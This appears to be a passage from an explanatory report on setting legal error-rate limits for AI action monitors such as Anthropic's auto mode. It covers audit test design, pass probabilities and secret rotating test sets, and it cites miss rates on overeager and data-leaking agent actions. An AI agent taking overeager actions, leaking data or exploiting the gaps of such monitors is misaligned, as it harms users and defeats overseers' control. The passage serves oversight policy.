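Lawmakers have good reason not to write a single error rate into law, because a monitor's error rate can depend heavily on the actions it is tested on. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's own traffic, but about 32% of the authorised actions it evaluated in the independent test with ambiguous requests. It would easily meet a legal limit of 1% on the first set but far exceed it on the second.

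A workable limit would have to fix the set of actions used to measure errors and cover both kinds of error, since a developer can reduce one by increasing the other. Suppose that the companies' January standards allowed a miss rate of up to 5% and a false positive rate of up to 1%, and that an outside auditor tested each monitor with planted actions. Requiring a perfect score would be unfair, because a monitor that misses only 1% of harmful actions would still fail a test containing 60 of them almost half the time. A larger test that allows a few mistakes separates good monitors from bad ones much better.

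| Test | Monitor passes with | Chance that a good monitor passes | Chance that a monitor at the limit passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 harmful actions | At most 4 misses | 95% (true miss rate 1%) | 3% (true miss rate 5%) |
| 2,000 harmless actions | At most 12 false blocks | 94% (true false positive rate 0.4%) | 4% (true false positive rate 1%) |

Auto mode has a published miss rate of 17% on overeager actions, so it would almost certainly fail the first test if all 200 actions were overeager. It would do better but still usually fail if most were attempts to leak data, of which it missed 5.7%. The choice of actions could therefore matter as much as the limit, and a developer that chose its own would have an incentive to pick ones that are easy to catch.

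The auditor would also have to keep the test actions secret, as Apollo did with its second set of attacks, and replace them regularly. Otherwise a developer could tune its monitor to recognise those 200 actions and pass without catching any more harm in real use.
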